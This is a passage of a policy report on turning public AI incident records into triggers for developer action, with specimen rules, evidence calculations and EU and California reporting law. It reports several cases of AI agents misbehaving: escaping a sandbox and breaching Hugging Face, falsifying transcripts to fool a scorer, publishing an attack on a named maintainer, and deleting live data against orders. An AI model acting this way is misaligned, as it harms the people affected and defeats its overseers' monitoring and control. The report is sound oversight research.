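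*T* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Applied to these databases, the formula gives a result that is hard to believe. Take the seven workflow failures in the AIID's batch for February to April and add Yue's emails, which makes eight agent incidents. At least five also appear in the Observatory's data, which contain 698 incidents. The estimated total is then at most

8 × 698 ÷ 5 ≈ 1,117

This would mean that the Observatory had found at least 62% of all such events worldwide, using only X posts with a picture or a link. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think under-reporting is substantial even within X.

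The estimate fails because the lists aren't independent. A story that spreads on X is more likely to reach a newspaper, and a newspaper story sends more people to X. Famous events are therefore on both lists and obscure ones mostly on neither. The following invented example has 10,000 events, of which 100 are famous:

| | Events | In the news database | In the tracker | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
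| Famous | 100 | 50 | 90 | 45 |
| Obscure | 9,900 | 1 | 594 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 51 | 684 | 45 |

The true number is 10,000 events, but the formula gives 51 × 684 ÷ 45, or about 775, which is mostly an estimate of how many events are famous.

When the lists overlap too much, statisticians can sometimes treat the estimate as a minimum, but that isn't safe here because false reports in the tracker increase *n*₂ and missed matches between the lists reduce *m*, and both errors push the estimate up. Adding AIM and AIAAIC wouldn't solve the problem either, because the method needs a list that doesn't depend on publicity. Statisticians can model some of the dependence between three or more lists, but AIM and the AIID draw on much of the same news, and AIAAIC also works from public sources.

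A simpler and more promising correction is for the developer to use the same outlets, search terms and classifier version throughout. This removes artificial jumps such as the Kosovo cluster, but it can't correct for changes in what people notice, report or find interesting.

It can also compare two kinds of event that should attract similar coverage, such as deletions an agent made against orders and deletions it made by mistake. In the formula for the expected number of records, *n* = *N* × *p* × *d*, wider use of agents raises *N* for both. If reporting also changes equally for both, the ratio between the two counts depends only on how likely each kind of event is. If both counts doubled, that would suggest more use or more publicity, but if only the forbidden deletions doubled, the developer would have a reason to investigate the model. The comparison would be unreliable if journalists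 became especially interested in stories about rogue AI, as they may well have done after the Hugging Face breach.

The most direct correction is for a developer to check how many of the events its staff have confirmed in its own logs appear in any public record. If three of 200 do, *d* is about 1.5%, and each public record represents about 67 events. If none of 100 does, *d* is probably below 3%. The true figure may be lower still, because events that monitors can catch are probably also easier for users to notice. A developer can repeat the check every few months to learn whether publicity has changed, but it can't apply the result to a rival with different customers, products and disclosure habits.

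## Writing a trigger rule that uses public records

Because news coverage is uneven, a developer has to decide how much to do in response to a public record alone. A direct rule requires the developer to act as soon as a record appears. An inquiry rule requires it to search its own logs and act on what it finds. A count rule requires it to review its models when the number of records rises by a set amount.

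### Direct, inquiry and count rules

A direct rule might read: "If the AIID adds an incident in which our agent deleted data against orders, we will remove the agent's ability to delete data within three days." Anyone can see the record and its date, so the developer can't postpone the deadline by disputing the facts or investigating slowly. This helps when outsiders have little reason to trust the developer.

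The drawback is that a false record has the same effect as a true one. How often false records would trigger a direct rule depends on the source. The Observatory reportedly counted 306 incidents in July 2026. If a quarter of them involved one company's models, a direct rule using these records would have required the company to act about 2.5 times a day, probably in most cases on evidence with the lowest qualifying score. The AIID adds far fewer agent incidents, but often months late, and its editors record allegations without ruling on them. A direct rule therefore makes sense only if the required step takes little work, such as a day spent testing the agent.

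An inquiry rule can work with much weaker reports, because a report only has to help the developer find the right session. OpenAI already handles outside reports in roughly this way under its governance framework.

The main danger of an inquiry rule is that the developer judges itself and has good reasons to find nothing. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the AIID's founder, McGregor (2026), explains that a company may have to hand over its written account of a harm in a lawsuit, so the companies that best understand a failure are also the most reluctant to document it. He advises them to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to their liability. This could make products safer, but it wouldn't help outsiders find out whether a trigger had been met.

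In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer that fears such a lawsuit could leave an inquiry open indefinitely or call the evidence inconclusive. An inquiry rule therefore needs a deadline, a default outcome if the developer misses it, and someone outside the company who can check the result.

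A count rule can detect a pattern of small events, none of which would justify action alone, and it can tolerate some false records. But the count also rises when more people use agents or post about them, and it rises late. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 on their scale, where incidents are widespread, the systems responsible may already be widely used.

Fabricated reports affect the three rules differently. One convincing forgery is enough to set off a direct rule. Under a rule based on incident counts, ten forgeries would double the monthly count of a developer that averages ten recorded incidents a month. Under an inquiry rule, forgeries waste staff time but can't lead to a product restriction unless the developer finds a matching session. Ruling out a thousand fake screenshots at five minutes each would take about 83 hours.

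The best combination for most developers is an inquiry rule for single events and a count rule that only starts a review.

### A specimen two-stage rule

The rule below is for a company that develops AI agents. Its time limits are illustrative. Clauses 1 to 3 cover the first stage, in which staff decide whether to open an inquiry, and the rest cover the inquiry and its consequences.

1. Every working day, staff check new entries in the AIID and AIM, any incidents the Loss of Control Observatory has published, and complaints from users, victims, journalists and regulators.
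2. They open an inquiry if a report describes a specific act by an agent, an instruction or standing limit that the act broke, and a detail they can look for in the logs, such as a time, an account name or the agent's exact words. The standing limits are that, without permission, an agent may not enter other people's systems, delete live data, publish an attack on a named person or interfere with monitoring.
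3. The report must concern one of the developer's models or products, unless nobody has yet identified the model responsible.
4. Staff preserve the relevant logs at once. They have 72 hours from the time the report appeared in a watched source or reached any employee, whichever came first, to find the session or rule out the developer's models.
5. The event is confirmed if it is more likely than not that the developer's model carried out the act, that it had enough information to know the act was forbidden, and that nobody steered it into the act. Staff don't have to prove a motive.
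6. A safety team that doesn't answer to the product's managers makes the decision. An outside assessor with access to the logs sees every decision and can reverse it.
7. After confirming an event, the developer has 24 hours to remove the permission that the agent misused, in every product. It restores the permission when the assessor agrees that staff have found the cause and that the fix works in tests.
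8. Within seven days of the decision, the developer publishes the dates of the report and the match, the model version, the decision and the reasons for it. Every three months, it publishes how many inquiries it opened, confirmed, rejected and left unresolved.

The 72-hour limit is realistic for a developer that monitors its agents well. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This test probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the breach and knew what the system had to catch. A September incident is better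 evidence, though it is only one case. When a model in training reached the live internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

Finding the source of an outside report can take longer, especially if the report doesn't identify the model. Still, three days is within the range regulators already use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for reporting serious incidents. The three-day limit in the specimen rule covers only finding the session and reaching a first decision, and the developer can take longer to establish the cause.

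Clause 6 goes further than OpenAI's current arrangements. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review the company's safety determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is better than leaving the determinations to a product team, but neither body is outside the organisation.

In November 2026, OpenAI also signed access agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that the assessors may see monitoring systems, source code and training data when an evaluation requires it. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A developer could copy these terms for its own assessor.

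Apollo's team couldn't do everything clause 6 describes. It has six people for four months, and it will look at training and internal use, whereas many public reports come from customers. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

The closest existing model for clause 8 is OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026. It covers which examples OpenAI will report, how it will disclose them and what each report will include. OpenAI released it with six reports on worrying behaviour from the previous six months. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) covered the release as news of a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

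The framework is voluntary, and readers can't tell from six reports how many cases OpenAI considered. California's figure of 80 is an allegation and may use a different definition, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI withheld anything. If OpenAI also published how many cases it had examined and rejected, outsiders could see how selective its disclosures were.

The published reasons should state which condition the developer found to be met. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It said that both the Hugging Face breach and the possible "Critical" cyber rating of an unreleased model, Astra, had made its work on safeguards more urgent. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune describes a written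 commitment to pause that applied to the rating, so a breach alone might not lead to another pause.

A developer doesn't need a new policy document for such a rule. When OpenAI decides that a model's remaining risks are acceptable, it writes down its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. A confirmed event under clause 5 could be one of those conditions. The rule could also go in the safety documentation that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's guidelines for that documentation already have a section on investigating misalignment incidents.

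### How much a screenshot and a log each prove

Clause 5 requires staff to judge whether an event is more likely than not to have happened. They can use Bayes' rule, the same odds calculation that helps distinguish disobedience from a misunderstanding.

Suppose a user claims that an agent deleted files against orders, and that one such claim in ten is true. The odds then start at 1 to 9. The remaining inputs are also invented for illustration:

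- Users post a convincing screenshot with 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so a screenshot multiplies the odds by 4.
- Staff find a session that seems to match in 90% of true cases and 1% of false ones, so a match multiplies the odds by 90.

| Evidence | Odds that the event was real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Claim and screenshot | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Claim, screenshot and matched log | 40 to 1 | 98% |
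| Claim and matched log, ignoring the screenshot | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Claim and screenshot, but no match in the logs | 1 to 22 | 4% |

The screenshot triples the probability but leaves it well below half, so the developer shouldn't restrict a product because of it. The matched log raises the probability almost to certainty, and the probability would be nearly as high without the screenshot. The screenshot is mainly useful for helping staff find the session, because it may show the agent's exact words or the time.

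Additional screenshots add less evidence than they seem to, because one person could have forged them all. If staff treated three screenshots as independent evidence, the probability would rise to 88%. A shared chat link is better evidence because the chatbot company can check it immediately.

The 1% figure holds only if staff search honestly and the agent couldn't alter the log. A developer could avoid its duty by reporting that it didn't find the session, so the outside assessor must also see the rejected cases.

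A failed search is strong evidence against an event only if the logs are nearly complete. If the developer keeps logs for half of its sessions, the probability that the event happened is about 20% after a failed search, compared with 4% in the table. The developer should then call the case unresolved rather than claim that the event never happened.

### Missing logs

The rule must also discourage a developer from keeping poor logs. If the developer lost or never recorded a log it should have kept, the specimen rule treats the event as confirmed and removes the permission for 30 days. Staff can use that time to look for other evidence, such as backups or the customer's records.

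Someone could abuse this default by inventing a session and claiming it took place on a day with no logs, so it should apply only if billing or account records show that the user was running the agent at the time. A developer may have these records even when it doesn't store conversations.

In other cases, the developer never had a right to the log. A customer may run an open-weight model on its own computers, or have a contract that forbids the developer from storing its sessions. Staff should then ask the customer for its logs. If the customer has none or refuses, staff can run the same model many times with the instructions and permissions described in the incident report. If the model repeatedly breaks the limit, the developer has a reason to act whether or not the incident report was true. If it doesn't, the case remains unresolved.

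An altered log should count as missing. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts, so staff should, where possible, compare logs with records the agent couldn't reach, such as the victim's.

### Incidents with another developer's model

Many companies build products on models they didn't develop. The product company may have the full record of the session, while only the model's developer can retrain the model. Under the specimen rule, whichever company receives the report tells the other within 24 hours. The product company removes the misused permission, and the model's developer tests whether the model behaves the same way in other products.

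If a rival made both the model and the product, the developer has no logs to search and no duty to decide what happened. It passes the report to the rival and has 30 days to test its own agents in a similar situation. It doesn't need to wait for confirmation, because a test takes little effort and could reveal a weakness even if the report is false.

The developer must first work out which of its rivals' incidents are relevant. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, describe how Trustible, an AI governance company that sponsors the AIID, uses the database for this purpose. Trustible's clients keep an inventory of the AI systems they use, and its software links each system to past incidents that could happen again in the same kind of work.

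Searching for the name of a vendor or model works badly for this. A popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, most of which don't matter to a particular customer. At the same time, the most relevant incident may involve a different model. Trustible therefore compares what each system was for, in three steps:

1. For each AIID incident, a language model writes a short statement of the system's intended use, as someone might have written it before anything went wrong.
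2. For each system in a customer's inventory, it writes a similar statement and leaves out details about data handling, controls and review.
3. Software converts the statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, known as embeddings, and finds the incidents whose statements are closest to the customer's.

The rewriting is necessary because an incident report mostly describes a failure, while an inventory describes a purpose. The two are much easier to compare once both are statements of purpose. In the post's example, a company that uses AI to suggest code as its programmers type can find an incident in which a different tool produced unlicensed code. Many companies keep parts of their inventory confidential, but the method works with whatever a customer is willing to disclose.

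A developer could use the same method for the 30-day tests. If it sells a coding agent that can change databases, the search should find incidents in which other coding agents deleted live data, whoever made the model. The method is much less useful for deciding whether the developer's own model was responsible, because that depends on which model was involved, not on what the product is for.

Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may misdescribe an intended use, and that a use with no matching incident may still be risky. Their post gives no figures for how often the matches are right or how often customers change anything because of them. The case study shows that a company can use the AIID in its routine checks, but it is weak evidence that the checks prevent harm, because it lacks these figures and Kornilova works for Trustible.

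### Three events under the specimen rule

The table applies the rule to the Hugging Face breach, the attack on a matplotlib maintainer, and the deletion of PocketOS's production database by an agent in Cursor.

| Stage | Hugging Face breach | matplotlib attack | PocketOS database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July | The maintainer's blog and posts on X | Public reports of the deletion |
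| Entry test | Passes: an unidentified agent entered another company's systems | Passes: an unidentified agent attacked a named person | Passes: the agent deleted live data |
| Matching | Due by 19 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Developers search for the agent's account name | Cursor's maker and the model's developer look for the session |
| Proof | Confirmed: agents wrote that the attack was out of scope | Confirmed if nobody asked for the attack | Confirmed if the agent could see that the database was live |
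| Result | Stop the tests and close the agents' route to the internet | Require approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person | Remove permission to delete live data, or close the case as an error |

The breach passes the entry test only because of the exception for unidentified models. Without that exception, OpenAI would have had no duty to check whether its agents were responsible until it already knew they were. The exception would have required every developer under such a rule to check whether its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Contacting Hugging Face might have answered that question quickly, because its investigation found the name of an OpenAI server.

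Even so, the rule would have gained OpenAI only about a day, and the attack was already over. An inquiry rule is a backup for when a developer's own monitoring has failed.

The standing limits matter in the matplotlib case because, as far as anyone has shown, nobody had told the agent not to attack the maintainer. A rule that covered only explicit instructions would have excluded the highest-scoring incident in the Observatory's data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the agent's owner later shared its system prompt, the instructions that set its role, and that these weren't explicitly designed to cause such behaviour. This makes it less likely that the owner ordered the attack. But the owner chose what to share, and checking whether that prompt was in use and what other messages the agent received would require the log.

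The AIID's summary didn't identify the model, so several developers would have had to search their logs for the agent's account name. If none found it, the agent might have been running on an open-weight model, or the logs might have been incomplete. The case would remain unresolved, but the public would know which developers had searched.

For PocketOS, the decision depends on what the agent could see. If the live database had a clear label, the developer would confirm the event even if the agent overlooked the label. The rule covers some careless errors as well as deliberate disobedience, which is acceptable because the remedy suits both and proving a motive could take weeks. If the database had no label and looked like part of the test system, the developer would close the case as an error but could still advise customers to keep their agents away from live data.

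### A count rule with the Observatory's figures

The developer also needs a rule for small events that become more common. Suppose it promises to start a review when the number of recorded incidents in a 32-day period is at least double the number in an earlier period of the same length. The Observatory's count for all developers rose from 65 to 319 between the first and last such periods in its study. Whether the rule applies depends on what the developer divides by:

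| Measure | Calculation | Rise | At least double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 319 ÷ 65 | 4.9 times | Yes |
| Incidents per post that passed pre-screening | 4.9 ÷ 1.7 | 2.9 times | Yes |
| Incidents per use, if use of agents grew fivefold | 4.9 ÷ 5 | 0.98 times | No |

Dividing by the growth in posts roughly corrects for people talking more about AI misbehaviour. The fivefold growth in use is hypothetical, but it would leave the rate per use flat. The rate per use at least doubled only if use grew by a factor of about 2.5 (4.9 ÷ 2) or less. The developer shouldn't divide by the growth in both posts and use, because wider use leads to more posts and the same growth would be corrected for twice.

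Only the developer knows how many sessions its agents ran in which the event could have happened, and that number is decisive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also think that without data from developers' internal monitoring, nobody can determine how many events go unreported.

A developer that doesn't want to reveal how much customers use its agents could publish a usage index, with the first period set to 100, and let the outside assessor check the underlying figures. An index of 500 in the last period would show fivefold growth without revealing the number of sessions. If the developer refuses to publish the index, the review goes ahead on the raw incident count, so the developer can't avoid a review by withholding usage data.

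The rule also needs a minimum baseline, because small counts are more likely to double by chance. If incidents are independent and average ten per period, the chance of 20 or more in a given period is about 0.3%, compared with about 5% for eight or more when the average is four. A developer that averages fewer than ten incidents per period should use longer periods or rely on the inquiry rule.

A count rule can be slow even with enough incidents. In the 88 days between the first and last periods of the Observatory's study, incidents averaged about 1.8 times the first period's daily rate, so the raw count might not have doubled until February. News of the figures reached AIM only on 27 March, 46 days after the start of the final period.

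To reduce the effect of forgeries, the developer should exclude any report that an inquiry has ruled out, as long as it does so for both periods. Once the review starts, staff have 30 days to compare confirmed events per session across model versions. If the rate has risen for one version, they restrict that version as they would after a single confirmed event. If it has risen for every version at once, they should first check whether customers have started giving the agents riskier work.

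## Legal and confidential incident reports as a second source

The specimen rule relies on what users, victims and journalists make public. Developers must also report some incidents to governments, and these reports could contain facts that public records usually lack, such as the exact model and the date the developer learned of the event. They would help with a misalignment trigger only if the law covers the relevant events and someone outside the government can read the reports.

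### Serious incidents under EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for models and for the systems built on them. According to the law firm Freshfields, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models, must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must report to national authorities. The high-risk duty doesn't apply yet. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says it will start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

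For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these deadlines:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
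| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can't wait to report until it has proof that its model was responsible. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes, for example, that reasonable suspicion is enough when infrastructure fails. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

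These deadlines all depend on what happened to the victim, not on whether the model disobeyed. If an agent hides its actions from its developer but causes none of the listed harms, the developer does not have to report it.

The categories are also vague. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says the Code leaves open questions about the criteria for reporting serious incidents. "Cyberattacks" could mean only attacks on a developer's model, or also attacks by the model. If it includes both, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face breach, five days after it discovered its agents' role on 20 July. But most of those agents ran on an unreleased research model, and lawyers could dispute whether the duty to report covers a model that no customer can use.

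### SB 53 on loss of control and deception

California's law names both loss of control and deception of the developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
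- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring"

Deception counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke it, and only if it shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially risen.

Politicians and officials have sometimes described these categories inaccurately. One injured person is enough under the loss-of-control clause, but at a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said that loss of control had to threaten 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. She complained that this left "gaping holes", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She is right that there are holes, because an agent could wipe a thousand companies'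 databases without triggering that clause if nobody was hurt.

*Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises the reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits deception, which is the most useful category for a misalignment trigger because it is the only one that requires no harm.

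The deception clause is still narrow. The model has to deceive its developer, so an agent that lies to a customer about a deleted file or openly ignores an order doesn't qualify. The law also covers only "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and encourages but doesn't require reports about others. That limit has already mattered. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one of the models in her company's three intrusions was not a frontier model.

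The table applies both sets of rules to some of the year's best-documented events. The EU column assumes the model falls under the Code.

| Event | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw deletes Summer Yue's emails | No: no injury, and no deception of the developer | Probably not: the loss was too small |
| A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's production database | No: property damage counts only above $1 billion | Perhaps, as serious harm to property |
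| An agent publishes an attack on a matplotlib maintainer | No, unless someone was physically hurt | Unlikely, unless it seriously harmed his mental health |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems | No | Perhaps, as a cyberattack |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Perhaps, as a cyberattack |

### California's decision on the Hugging Face breach

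The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local adds that the law didn't cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models either.

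The decision is reasonable on the facts public that day. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. But Snow spoke 16 days before outside investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had falsified transcripts to fool the test's scorer, which was arguably an attempt to subvert monitoring. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations might not apply. The forgeries would then still have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI could argue that they didn't, because the ones investigators found were small trials of the technique.

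If they did, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report from the time it discovered the incident. (The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.)

According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed in August that developers should have to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face breach closely fits that description. The requirement wouldn't cover an agent that deletes its own user's data, or one that evades only its developer's controls.

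### What rivals and the public see

Outsiders would learn very little even from a reportable event. SB 53 requires the state's form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The form doesn't have to include the model's version or instructions, or any evidence.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist or a rival can't demand a copy. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law doesn't list other developers as recipients. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. A reader might learn from it that developers reported three cases of deception, but not whose models were involved or when. The totals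 could also be incomplete, because Cal OES may let developers comply through an equivalent federal scheme that sends nothing to California.

No authority appears to have published incident data under these laws by late 2026. The Cal OES page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lets developers and the public submit reports confidentially but shows none. Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it can't have produced any reports yet. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say that SB 53 inspired frameworks in New York and Illinois. They argue that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

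Voluntary reporting doesn't fill the gap. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of the 13 AI companies in a Stanford study regularly produced incident reports.

### A trigger with legal force

SB 53's penalties may help a misalignment trigger more than its incident reports do. A large developer, defined as one with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the company also included the specimen rule in its framework, missing the 72-hour deadline could break the law even when the underlying event was too minor to report.

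The attorney general could then seek up to $1 million per violation, but that is at most 0.2% of such a company's revenue, so the fine alone wouldn't deter much. The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report the developer's violations to the attorney general. An engineer who saw managers ignore a confirmed event could therefore report them, which partly solves the problem that outsiders can't see when a duty began.

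The developer could still weaken the rule later, since the law lets it change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legal force might also make companies reluctant to write precise triggers, because a vague promise to "respond appropriately" is much harder to break.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has a different way to learn about failures people would rather hide. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator. A pilot or air traffic controller who makes a mistake can describe it to NASA. Its analysts may call back with questions, then remove the names and add the account to a public database. The regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

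The system works because the body that collects the reports can't punish anyone and reporters gain something by being honest. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but gives developers no immunity. The attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, may handle the same reports. Developers therefore have a legal reason to report as little as the law allows, and the public can't tell what they left out.

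An AI version of NASA's system might have helped before the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI's on-call staff found that agents were communicating through a shared package store. If a staff member had reported this to a neutral body, other developers could have checked their own package stores, and an outside analyst might have asked why the test was still running. But an engineer who saw no need to stop the test might not have reported the communication either.

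Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so an account of a missed radio call could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a description of tens of thousands of agents taking a cyber test would narrow the list to two or three. Editors could remove more detail, but that might include the package store, the detail other developers need.

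### Sharing among developers

By late 2026, developers had some private channels for sharing information but no equivalent of NASA's database. Several developers are parties to the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that his company had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with the US and UK governments' AI institutes, among others. Such lessons are useful for designing a better sandbox, but rivals can't learn the facts of each event from them, and outsiders can't use them to check whether a developer has kept a promise.

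In the clearest case of one developer learning from another, the information was public. Guru told the hearing that published accounts of the Hugging Face breach had prompted the search in which Anthropic found its three intrusions. The organisations that Claude entered had names very similar to those of the fictional targets in the test, so other developers now know to check for similar names. Confidential reports to California would not have prompted Anthropic's search or given other developers this information.

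Confidential reporting systems are probably better for collecting near misses and embarrassing mistakes, which developers would otherwise keep to themselves. Public reports are better for checking whether a developer kept its commitment, because this requires the company's name and the dates, which confidential systems remove.

One compromise is a sealed report, which the developer would file with an independent body on the day it learned of an event. The body would publish the filing date and the developer's name immediately, and the contents after 90 days, without personal names or security details. A watchdog could then confirm when the developer's time limit began. Developers would probably write less candidly than pilots do in confidential safety reports, since they would know the contents would be published. They could also avoid filing by deciding that no incident had occurred, so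 an outside assessor would still have to review the cases they dismissed.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

Records from different countries would be easier to combine if they had the same fields. In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for this purpose. The criteria cover the incident, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the data, the model, and the system's task and output. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) seeks to align the EU's incident monitoring with the framework "wherever possible".

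The criteria for date, severity of harm and model would be the most useful for a trigger. The criteria for the system's task could help a developer find incidents in products like its own. Information about the industry or economic setting matters more to a government that wants to know where harm is concentrated.

Like the OECD's definitions, the framework is built around harm, so a report could describe the damage, the victims and the technology in detail without stating what the system had been told to do. Adding more criteria might not help, because a volunteer or a busy engineer may leave most of a 29-part form blank. Anyone who wants better records of misalignment should therefore ask for as little as possible.

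### A minimum record for misalignment

Adding six fields to a public record would make it good enough to start an inquiry. The table lists each field with the gap it addresses in existing records and what an editor could enter for Yue's emails.

| Added field | Gap it would fill | Entry for Yue's emails |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version, or who could identify them | The AIID lists OpenClaw but not the model behind it | Unidentified; Yue could say which model she connected |
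| The instruction or limit in its exact words, and whether the agent could see it | The AIID and AIM only paraphrase what Yue told the agent | "don't action until I tell you to"; the agent may have lost it |
| Any human steering | The matplotlib case depends on whether the operator asked for the attack | None reported |
| The best evidence and who holds it | Neither database rates evidence, and the AIID kept "Reportedly" after OpenAI's admission | Yue's own account; she may have the log |
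| Dates of the event, the developer's knowledge and publication | OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the public knew anything | 23 February; unknown; 23 February |
| A detail for finding the session, kept private if necessary | The Observatory removes usernames | Yue's account name and the time of the deletions |

An editor should write "unknown" in a field instead of leaving it blank, so developers can see which facts nobody has established. In Yue's case, the entry would show that asking her one question could identify the company that had to act.

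The checklist deliberately omits the agent's action and the harm because existing records already describe them, if only briefly. It omits concealment because outsiders can rarely see it, so the developer has to look for it in the logs. It also omits the number of uses, which isn't a fact about a single event and belongs in the usage index that the developer publishes for its count rule.

Editors would have little extra work if they filled in these fields only for incidents that involve agents. The AIID's group that includes agents had 11 incidents from May to July 2026, so the database's editor would have had at most 66 fields to complete in three months. Many of the answers are in articles he already reads.

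Cal OES could ask for the same facts, because SB 53 sets out what the agency's form must include and doesn't rule out further questions. The answers would stay confidential unless the developer published them, which it could do because the exemption from the public records law only prevents other people from demanding a report.
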